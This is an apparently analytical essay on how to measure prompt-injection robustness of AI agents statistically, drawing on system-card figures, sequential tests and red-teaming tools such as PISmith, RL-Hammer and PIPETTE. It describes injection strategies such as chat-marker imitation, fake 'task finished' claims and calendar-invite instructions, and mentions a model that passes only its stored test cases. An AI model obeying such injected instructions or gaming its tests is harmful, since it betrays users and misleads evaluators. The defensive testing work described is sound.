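Littlewood and Wright took up this problem because of a dispute about a nuclear reactor's protection software. The operator had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. Showing this takes about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. If a failure occurred, engineers would have to find and repair the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This seemed strict, because successes before the failure would not count.

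Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. Software that fails early in its first test probably came from a poor process or a hard problem, which will also affect the next version. If testers kept restarting, the software would eventually pass by luck, even if nobody had repaired it. When attacks on an email assistant succeed 1% of the time, it takes about 1,900 trials on average to get 299 clean ones in a row, and an automated test can run that many in about a day.

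Their alternative starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and updates on every run so far. The initial test takes 4,602 clean runs. One failure raises the total to 6,635 runs, regardless of when it occurs. The repaired software must therefore complete 6,634 more runs without failing if the failure came on the first run, 5,635 if it came on run 1,000, and 2,033 if it came on run 4,602. By the same method, an assistant would need about 450 clean trials after the repair if the first successful attack came in trial 20, and about 220 if it came in trial 250.

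Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about the shorter retest after a late failure. They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, for example that the system has about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 emergencies without a failure. The initial test is the same length, but every retest is longer than the test before it. Even a failure on the last run leads to a retest of 4,627 runs.

Both versions assume that the repair did not raise the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for removing the fault, since nobody knows how much it contributed to that rate, but they admit that their model leaves out repairs that increase it.

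### Old trials and new versions

That omission matters a lot for a language model, because retraining or replacing the model can change its behaviour on any input. Clean trials of the old version count towards the new one only if something links the two success rates. Sun and colleagues cite an agent that tests scientific hypotheses, whose rate of false discoveries on one benchmark rose from 8% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5. deVadoss limits any claim about a failure rate to a frozen configuration of the model, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits.

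It is safer to count earlier failures against a fix than to count earlier successes in its favor. A cautious company could calculate the retest length from both Littlewood and Wright's rule and its own schedule of allowances, then use the longer one. It would then never use the shorter retests after a late failure.

The attacks also stop being a fair test once developers have studied which ones succeeded and built the next fix around them. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, a version that gives the right answer on every stored test case and the wrong one on everything else. A filter that had memorised the test emails would do this. *ProxyGuard* (2026) points out that dividing the error allowance doesn't help, because the schedule assumes fresh data for every candidate. The old attacks are still worth replaying to check whether a fix has stopped working, but the trials that count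 towards the claim need new attacks.

In their own procedure, Sun and colleagues freeze each version, test it on newly simulated data and apply the shrinking allowance. They tried it on two data-analysis agents, one for drug studies and one for product launches, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing ten rounds of updates. The target was a false-positive rate of 5%. Without the procedure, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, and with it they stayed at or below 4.5%. The agents' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates would have given them. Fresh data was easy to simulate in both cases, but new prompt injections take some ingenuity to write.

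Model updates raise the same problem even when nobody is trying to fix anything. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a sequential test that compares a new version's behaviour with the old one's. They stripped the safety training from three open models, saved ten altered versions of each and measured how toxic their answers were. For one of the models, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. Such a test is useful for flagging changes, but it starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that there was too little data. If the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, 300 trials would contain only about three extra successes.

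Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, instead require separate evidence for concluding that there was "no meaningful change". Their test continues until there is enough evidence to conclude that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, and it keeps the total risk of a wrong verdict below a chosen level. They tested it on question answering rather than attacks. In security, the tolerance would have to be chosen carefully because small losses accumulate. If every update may raise the attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points, ten updates can raise it by two points. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing each release with a fixed reference version, or setting a budget for the total loss.

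### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Wald's test lets testers check the results after every trial, but they must follow its stopping rule. Newer methods let them stop or continue for any reason. Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods as a bet. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the fix is too weak. The bets are fair if the claim is true, so a large profit is evidence that it is false.

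For the email assistant, the claim is that each attack has at least a 1% chance of success. Let a clean trial multiply the sceptic's money by 0.999/0.99 and a successful attack multiply it by 0.1. These are Wald's multipliers turned upside down. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the expected multiplier is

(1 − *p*)(0.999/0.99) + 0.1*p*,

which equals 1 when *p* is 1% and is lower when *p* is higher. Under the claim, then, the sceptic cannot expect to gain on any trial, whatever happened before it. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. The testers can therefore accept the fix as soon as it does, with a false-pass risk of at most 5%. That takes 332 clean trials, or 586 if one attack succeeds. The clean route is only six trials longer than Wald's.

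Statisticians call the sceptic's money a test martingale when its expected value stays level if the claim being tested is true. An e-value is a more general measure of evidence. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. A confidence sequence uses the same idea to give a running estimate, with bounds that the tester updates after each trial and that all hold simultaneously with, say, 95% confidence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that these intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary confidence intervals.

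Bayesian methods offer another way around the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses them to decide when an evaluation has enough data. It relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the starting belief, not on why the tester stopped. Ramdas and colleagues agree, as long as the starting belief is genuine and is set before the data are collected. They warn that using a default starting belief for convenience can cause serious trouble.

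### Choosing each attack in the light of earlier results

Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it, seldom draw their attacks at random. They adjust each attack after reading the response to the last one. This breaks the independence that the zero-failure formula needs, but the bet remains valid. It requires the sceptic's expected gain on each trial to be zero or less given everything that came before, and this still holds if the tester used earlier results to choose the attack. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes this stronger property from ordinary validity at any stopping time, which may assume that the process generating the data stays the same.

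However, this conclusion covers only the attacks the tester actually ran. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, … now stand for each attack's chance of success at the moment it was run. These chances may differ. For a given average, a run of clean trials is most likely when they are all equal, so unequal chances cannot make the test easier to pass. When the sceptic's money reaches 20, the tester can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the average of these chances so far is below 1%. Howard and colleagues also describe the target of their confidence sequences as an average along the sequence, which requires neither independence nor a common success rate.

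Another attacker would run different attacks, with different chances of success that the calculation doesn't include. Suppose a tester tries 332 variations on a fake invoice, none of which can work, while an instruction disguised as a calendar invitation would work every time. The sceptic's money reaches 20, and the conclusion is correct because the tester's average chance of success is zero, but an attacker who thinks of the invitation would succeed with one email. The results would have been the same if the invitation were harmless, so no analysis of them could distinguish the two cases. Even the same tester might try different attacks on a second run if an early response came out differently.

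Choosing questions adaptively does not always limit the conclusion in this way. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) picks each question from a fixed bank based on earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues use a similar method and can still estimate the change in accuracy over the whole bank, because they draw every prompt with a known probability and give more weight to the less likely ones. This correction works only if every prompt that could lower the estimate has some chance of being selected. Nobody has a list of all possible injections, and testers cannot select an attack they never thought of.

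Attackers may also learn faster than the tester if they see more of the model's output. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden information from seven models. Attackers who adapted their queries needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, but a few dozen when they also saw its full reasoning. A tester who saw only the answers would therefore poorly represent an attacker who could see both.

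Most published uses of sequential methods on language models measure accuracy, toxicity or reliability. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) comes closer to prompt injection. It certifies prompts for models that screen out malicious requests, by bounding the share of attacks they miss. The certificate may not hold if the mix of attacks changes, and it does not cover adaptive adversaries.

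To make a claim about a type of attacker, the company has to treat a whole campaign as one trial. It could hire separate teams, give them the same access and number of attempts, and count how many break the fix. If 29 independent campaigns all fail, the company can be 95% confident that another of the same kind has less than a 10% chance of succeeding. Campaigns cost far more than single injections, but each can provide much more evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break a weak system 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is weak rather than good fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on the weak system and 0.05% on the good one, the company would need about 4,400 trials without a success to get the same evidence. A failed campaign provides no evidence if campaigns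 of its kind break good and weak systems equally often, however high their success rate.

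## Repeated attempts: what developers' published measurements show

Testers can also measure the effect of persistence directly by attacking each scenario many times and recording how many scenarios have been breached after one, ten or a hundred attempts. Some AI developers publish these figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. These developers call each trial an attempt because the test imitates an attacker who keeps trying.

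### Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which selected attacks from a public competition that had worked on several models. One chart covers only indirect prompt injection, and another adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, but does not specify which chart they come from. The rates for rival models were as high as 92%.

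If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The published rate is a little lower at ten attempts and far lower at a hundred, probably because some scenarios are much weaker than others. The attacker succeeds early in the weak scenarios, where further attempts add nothing, but may fail even after a hundred attempts in the strong ones.

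A simple model with two kinds of scenario comes close to all three published figures. It assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios, and that no attempt ever succeeds in the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, and the 37% would be immune only to the attacks that Gray Swan had collected. Anthropic warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably do better.

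### Predicting many attempts from a few

The beta-binomial model allows for a smoother spread of scenarios. It assumes that each scenario has its own success rate, and that attempts within a scenario are independent at that rate. A beta distribution describes how the rates vary between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). Under this model, the share of scenarios that survive *N* attempts is

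Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

For large *N*, this share shrinks in proportion to *N* raised to the power −α. If α is 0.4, about 40% of the scenarios that survive a given number of attempts will also survive ten times as many. So if half of the scenarios survive 100 attempts, the model predicts that about 20% will survive 1,000. If all scenarios were equally weak, only 0.1% would.

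Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this model to forecast success after many attempts from a small test. They run *n* attempts on each of a set of harmful requests and count the successes for each request. They then find the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. Their best-performing forecast starts from the success rate measured after *n* attempts and extends it to *N*:

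forecast rate = 1 − (1 − measured rate) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

Fitting the beta distribution directly to the counts of successes allows for the uncertainty in each request's success rate. A request with a 2% success rate will usually show no successes in ten attempts, so a tester who estimated each rate separately and fitted the distribution to those estimates would treat that rate as zero. In a simulation with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that ten attempts per request gave much better estimates of α and β than five, and that 50 were almost as good as 1,000.

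The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25). A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points. The paper also shows why a single-attempt rate can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made simple changes to the text had a lower success rate than a rival method at first but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A company comparing two fixes at one attempt each could likewise choose the one that holds up worse against a persistent attacker.

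Feng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks rather than injections. They caution that the fitted values describe one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests, so a forecast may fail if any of these changes. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts. An iterative-adaptive attacker might learn from them, and the success rate would then rise faster than forecast.

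The Opus 4.5 figures give a rough idea of how well the beta-binomial model carries over to Gray Swan's benchmark. This table compares the published rates with four models, all of which start from 4.7% at one attempt:

| | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| All scenarios equally weak | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta-binomial, fitted to the rates at 1 and 10 | 33.6% | 85% | 99% |
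| Beta-binomial, fitted to the rates at 1 and 100 | 27% | 63% | 84% |
| 63% equally weak, 37% immune | 34% | 63% | 63% |

A forecast from the first ten attempts would have been 22 points too high at 100. Feng and colleagues' method would have had more data, since it uses the count for every scenario and usually more attempts. Even so, no beta-binomial curve passes through all three published rates. The last two rows agree at 100 attempts but are 21 points apart at 1,000, and we can't tell from the published rates alone which is closer to the truth beyond 100. A developer who wants to make a budget claim for 1,000 attempts should therefore run some scenarios that many times.

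### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by type of use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, tests the model alongside its predecessor Opus 4.8 in three types of use. It gives the attack success rate both by attempts and by scenarios broken. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Type of use | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
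|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 scenarios | 2.09%, 15 scenarios |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 scenarios | 5.11%, 8 scenarios |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 scenario | 0.25%, 1 scenario |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 scenarios | 0.08%, 1 scenario |
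| | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

The safeguards for coding and computer use are filters that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. Browser use has a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a second classifier to block dangerous actions.

Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8 in every type of use, but a single figure can't summarize either model's results well. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was more than four times as vulnerable in the browser as in coding. Turning extended thinking off raised the share of attempts that succeeded against it to 17.44% in coding but lowered it to 17.8% in the browser.

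The two ways of counting can also lead to different conclusions about which model is safer. In the browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 (3.70% of attempts against 0.93%). But they succeeded at least once in a similar number of scenarios, 11 on Opus 5 and 9 on Sonnet 5. Opus 5's weak scenarios were much easier to exploit on average, so an attacker with one attempt would be much more likely to succeed against Opus 5, while an attacker with ten would do about as well against either model.

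The card also replaces Gray Swan's older benchmark, on which recent Claude models had scored close to the best possible. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they worked on several models. The success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% is not comparable with Opus 4.5's 63%, because both the attacks and the number of attempts are different.

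GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, had rates of 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Its rate was about 15 times that of Opus 5 after one attempt, but ten times within 15. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

A 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts suggests that one attacker pursuing one user would usually fail. But Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and the injection had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against each, the attacker could expect about 20 successes. Differences between scenarios don't change that expected number, but they make the successes more likely to cluster.

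### Why 2,800 trials can be worth fewer than 200

Opus 5's 0.54% attack success rate in computer use comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, an attacker with 200 attempts at each would have broken about two thirds of them.

Repeated trials in one scenario tend to give similar results, so they add less evidence about other scenarios than the same number of trials in new ones. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the correlation *r* between two trials in the same scenario. The correlation is 0 if attacks are equally likely to succeed in every scenario, and 1 if each scenario's attacks either always succeed or always fail. In the beta-binomial model, *r* is 1/(α + β + 1).

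Suppose the average success rate is *p*, and testers run *m* trials in each scenario. With independent trials, the variance of the measured rate in one scenario would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. With clustering, every pair of trials in the scenario adds a covariance of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Adding up the pairs gives

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

Testers therefore divide the total number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* to get the effective sample size. For Opus 5 in computer use, the spread between the 14 scenarios gives an *r* of about 0.07. With 200 trials per scenario, even an *r* this small makes the divisor about 15, so the 2,800 trials are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. This estimate of *r* is very rough because only one scenario was broken.

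The formula also means that the trials in one scenario can never count for more than 1/*r* independent trials, however many the testers run. If *r* is 0.07, that limit is about 14, so most of the 200 attempts in each scenario added little to the estimate for computer use in general. They still helped show what a persistent attacker could do in the 14 scenarios tested.

Anthropic's browser tests have moved towards more environments with fewer attempts in each, which is the better design under this formula. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported success rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, with up to 100 in each web environment, so the test may have covered only a few dozen environments. The later test used 1,290 attempts across 129 environments.

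### No success in 129 browser scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The zero-failure formula gives an upper confidence bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%

at 95% confidence. The bound applies to the share of scenarios that an attacker of this kind can break within ten attempts, so as many as one in 43 could be vulnerable.

If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the bound on the success rate per attempt would be smaller, at 0.23%. That bound is valid for the average over these particular scenarios but too low for browser use in general. Without safeguards, the successful attacks on Opus 5 were heavily concentrated in 11 scenarios. If every scenario had carried the same 3.7% risk per attempt, the attacks would have broken about 40 within ten attempts. A beta-binomial model with those rates has an *r* of about 0.6. If the same *r* applies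 with auto mode on, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the bound per attempt is 1.5%.

Running the same scenarios more times would barely lower the bound. A thousand attempts in each of the 129 scenarios would be equivalent to about 215 independent attempts in total, which would lower the bound from 1.5% to 1.4%. Doubling the number of scenarios, with ten attempts in each, would lower it to 0.7%.

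Running more attempts per scenario would help detect attacks that rarely succeed. If 1% of attempts succeed in a scenario, there is a 90% chance that ten attempts will all fail, so the test could easily have missed several such scenarios. About 300 attempts per scenario would probably expose them. If those attempts also failed, Anthropic could make a stronger claim about persistent attackers in these 129 scenarios, though still not about other websites and tasks.

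The test has some strengths. Anthropic kept the environments out of training and chose them so that the agent always saw the attack. A program checked whether each attack had succeeded, whereas the Opus 4.5 browser test used another language model as the judge. But Anthropic curated the 129 environments rather than sampling at random from what users do, so the 2.3% bound holds for browsing in general only if the environments are typical.

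What the attackers knew also matters. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic describes the attackers in this group of tests as refining their attacks through contact with the model. It does not specify whether the red-teamers could study auto mode and design attacks to get around it. In the coding test, Anthropic reused an attacking program that had trained against earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, so the program was well adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5.

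Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is weaker for a product on public sale, where attackers can practise on their own accounts.

### What the developers leave out

Anthropic publishes more than its competitors, but its results still have gaps. The browser results cover Opus 5 with no safeguards and with auto mode. Users of Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always have at least the input filters, but Anthropic left out results for the filters alone, so a Cowork user who has auto mode off can't find their risk in the table. The card's prompt injection results also don't include the share of ordinary tasks that auto mode wrongly blocks, or the number of successes in each scenario, which outsiders would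 need to calculate *r* properly.

Safeguarded results for the same model can differ between cards. Opus 4.8's own card lists a safeguarded browser rate of 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's comparison of four developers' disclosures in spring 2026. The Opus 5 card lists 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with auto mode. VentureBeat also warns that customers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get the safeguards behind such figures.

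OpenAI published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, this small drop means the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not report how that rate grows with repeated attempts or how the model performs against attackers who adapt.

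Google said Gemini 3 had increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate. Meta, which releases its Llama models for anyone to run, reported that its separate safeguards reduced the attack success rate on the public benchmark AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat concludes that the four disclosures can't be used to compare the developers. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so their current practice may be different.

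Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. That could mean a large improvement or none, so the comparison doesn't narrow the bounds for Opus 5.

### Whether browser injection is solved

The Decoder reported the 0 in 129 result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article itself says that the result depends on auto mode, and that the attack success rate without it was 3.7%.

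Most of the improvement came from auto mode, which cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to none for Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode on, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is one successful attempt in 1,290, which could easily be chance. If browser injection has been solved, the solution is mostly the software around the model, which protects only the people who have it switched on.

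Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School, read the same system card differently. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he says preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to as support is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove such a general claim about prompt injection. The reader accepted that current models may always confuse trusted and untrusted text, but thought other designs might not.

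Another reader, Clive Robinson, argued from cryptography that two parties who share information an observer lacks can always hide a message from that observer. By analogy, an attacker could phrase an injection so that the model can interpret it but a filter can't. This is a good reason to doubt that any filter can catch every injection, but it is not an argument against restricting the agent's actions.

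Schneier's view is compatible with the test result, which supports a rate claim for one product configuration, one set of scenarios and ten attempts per scenario. An impossibility claim would need a different kind of evidence, and even a budget claim would need to cover attackers who can try more than ten times.

Anthropic's earlier results are also a reason for caution. When it tested Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and promised stronger attacks. The pattern of whole-number fractions in its results suggests that there were 14 scenarios, as in later tests. If so, the upper bound on the share of breakable scenarios was 19%. Less than three months later, attackers broke 78.6% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts against the next model, Opus 4.6, and 57.1% with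 safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. The attacks may have improved, the model may have become weaker, or both.

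## Varied attack sets: how much diversity a test needs

Even when the model stays the same, a test's result can depend heavily on which attacks it includes. He and colleagues put Meta's filter PromptGuard in front of an agent built on Qwen3-4B and ran several sets of static attacks in the same 420 scenarios. Two of the sets never succeeded, and for those 840 trials the zero-failure formula gives an upper confidence bound of 0.36% on the attack success rate. Another set, which used details of the agent's tools, succeeded in 31% of the scenarios.

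Testers can easily produce thousands of injections by having a language model reword existing ones. But a fix will stop nearly all rewordings of an attack strategy if it recognises the strategy, and few if it doesn't. The results therefore cluster by strategy, just as they cluster by scenario. If the correlation between two rewordings of the same strategy is 0.5, then 5,000 of them provide as much evidence about other strategies as two independent attacks would. At a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to 1.1 independent attacks. A few dozen rewordings are usually enough to check that a fix doesn't depend on the exact words of the original message.

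### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Automated attack tools are especially prone to repetition. PISmith and RL-Hammer use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model writes a batch for each scenario, the tool runs them against the target agent, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Against a strong defence, nearly every injection fails, so the model learns from a handful of successes and soon writes little else. *PISmith* calls this entropy collapse, where entropy is the unpredictability of the model's word choices. To counter it, PISmith rewards unpredictable wording when entropy falls below a threshold, and the reward is largest while successes are rare. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding injections that shared few phrases, or whose embeddings (lists of numbers representing their meaning) were far apart.

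In the PIPETTE study of November 2026, He and colleagues asked whether the tool that finds more attacks also gives developers better training material. They ran two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 scenarios from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the scenarios and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The counts were much closer against Llama-3.1-8B, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

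He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the results on 40 scenarios from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not in the training data. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers separating the speakers in a chat. The other two were iterative-adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per scenario. This table gives the share of scenarios broken by whichever of the three attacks did best:

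| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. However, three of the four differences are only one or two scenarios. Even the clearest difference, 19 against 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally vulnerable and the samples were independent. He and colleagues chose the 40 scenarios because static attacks had worked in them on the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are far higher than they would be across all of AgentDojo. The study is decent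 evidence that thousands of extra attacks did not help, but only weak evidence that they made the defence worse.

The experiment was about training, but a tester who uses the same tools to check a fix has the same problem. Zorz (2026) suggests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a customer who hears that an agent withstood thousands of attacks should ask how many of them were really different.

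### Measuring strategies instead of wording

RL-Hammer and PISmith both had safeguards against repetition, but those safeguards measured wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attack model earned its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same strategy. PISmith's safeguard is a bonus that shrinks once the success rate passes a threshold, which is when the model has found a strategy worth repeating. Measures of wording can also rate two injections as very different because they mention different email addresses and accounts, even though both work by claiming that the user's task is already finished.

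PIPETTE measures strategy coverage instead. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains, without reference to the particular task, how it diverts the agent. Software turns each explanation into a vector **x**, then looks for a small set of basic strategies from which it can rebuild all the explanations. If the columns of a matrix **D** are the basic strategies and **γ** lists how much of each one an explanation uses, the method chooses **D** and the weights to minimise

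½ Σ‖**x** − **Dγ**‖² + α Σ|**γ**|.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second penalises large weights, so that each explanation uses only a few strategies. He and colleagues call the result a strategy dictionary. A language model names and describes each of its 32 entries.

To score a new injection, the software finds the combination of entries that best matches it. A larger language model then grades how completely those entries explain the injection, and the grade is adjusted to a scale from 0 to 1. A reworded attack should score near 1 and a new strategy near 0.

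He and colleagues built dictionaries from each tool's successes at successive stages of training and used them to explain the ChatInject attacks. If a tool had kept finding relevant strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stalled or drifted down early on, even as its number of working injections grew.

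PIPETTE's attack tool adds a reward equal to 1 minus this score, given only if the injection works. It rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attack model can't get the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy. Its scores on ChatInject reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Models trained on its attacks also did best in all four settings of the table above, with 2.5% to 20% of scenarios broken. This does not prove that variety was the cause, because PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, at 8,299 and 2,112 injections. He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human judgement, and an attack model could learn to fool it much as RL-Hammer's learned to satisfy a wording measure. The results on attacks from outside the collection are some evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale.

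The full PIPETTE defence also trains the agent to check whether outside data contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. These are the shares of the 40 scenarios that the two adaptive searches broke before and after training:

| Model | Tree search (TAP) | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% before, 0% after | 17.5% before, 2.5% after |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% before, 2.5% after | 70% before, 5% after |
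| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% before, 5% after | 92.5% before, 10% after |

That is a large improvement, but 4 broken scenarios out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of 21%, even if the 40 were a random sample. The attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters. It could see the agent's actions and revise its injections, but its instructions included nothing about how PIPETTE works, so it was iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might succeed more often. They also ran the attack tool only against the original models, so it couldn't find weaknesses that the retraining introduced.

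### What a test should vary

Strategy is only one of the ways in which attacks differ. For the email assistant, a test should vary at least six things:

| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Claiming the user's task is finished, or posing as routine workflow data |
| Channel | The body of an email, an attachment, a calendar entry or a linked web page |
| Harmful action | Forwarding a file, deleting messages or changing a payment |
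| User task | Summarising mail, drafting a reply or booking a meeting |
| Language and format | English or another language, plain text, a table or code |
| Length of interaction | An injection that takes effect at once, or only after several steps |

A fix can work under some conditions and fail under others. In *GitInject*, the same text succeeded in a configuration file and failed in the description of a code change. Format mattered in He and colleagues' tests of spotlighting, a defence that marks off outside data from instructions. On Qwen3-4B, spotlighting lowered the success rate of attacks that simply told the agent to ignore its instructions from 25.2% to 17.4%. Against ChatInject, which imitates the chat's own markers, it lowered the rate only from 46.2% to 45.7%. Two other defences that kept average attack success rates below 4% on AgentDojo did worse on a second benchmark with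 different tasks and tools.

Harmful actions need finer categories than most tests use. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIRAJ* that "leaking private information" covers both passwords and social security numbers, and that an agent might leak either one in an email or a public post. Their system lists specific harms that an agent's tools make possible, then has a model write test cases for each. The model sees the earlier cases and has to change the sequence of actions or the source of the attack. This covered about 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes and twice as many sequences of actions as simpler ways of generating tests. These figures measure the variety of the tests, not the number of weaknesses they found.

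Nobody can test every combination thoroughly. With 40 strategies, 5 channels, 10 harmful actions, 20 user tasks, 6 languages and formats, and 3 lengths, there are 720,000 combinations. A practical plan uses stratified sampling, which sets a separate requirement for each value of the most important dimension and draws the others at random in each trial. Strategy is the natural choice for that dimension, because an attacker who finds a strategy that works can reuse it.

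Drawing the other dimensions at random keeps the trials within a strategy from being near-copies, but the strategy's measured success rate is then an average over those dimensions. Suppose a strategy works only in calendar entries, and a fifth of the trials use them. It could succeed there almost 5% of the time and still have an overall success rate below 1%. If the company has reason to worry about calendar entries, it should test them separately.

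### Testing 40 strategies separately

Suppose the company wants to show that each of 40 strategies succeeds less than 1% of the time. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes 299 trials per strategy, or 11,960 in all.

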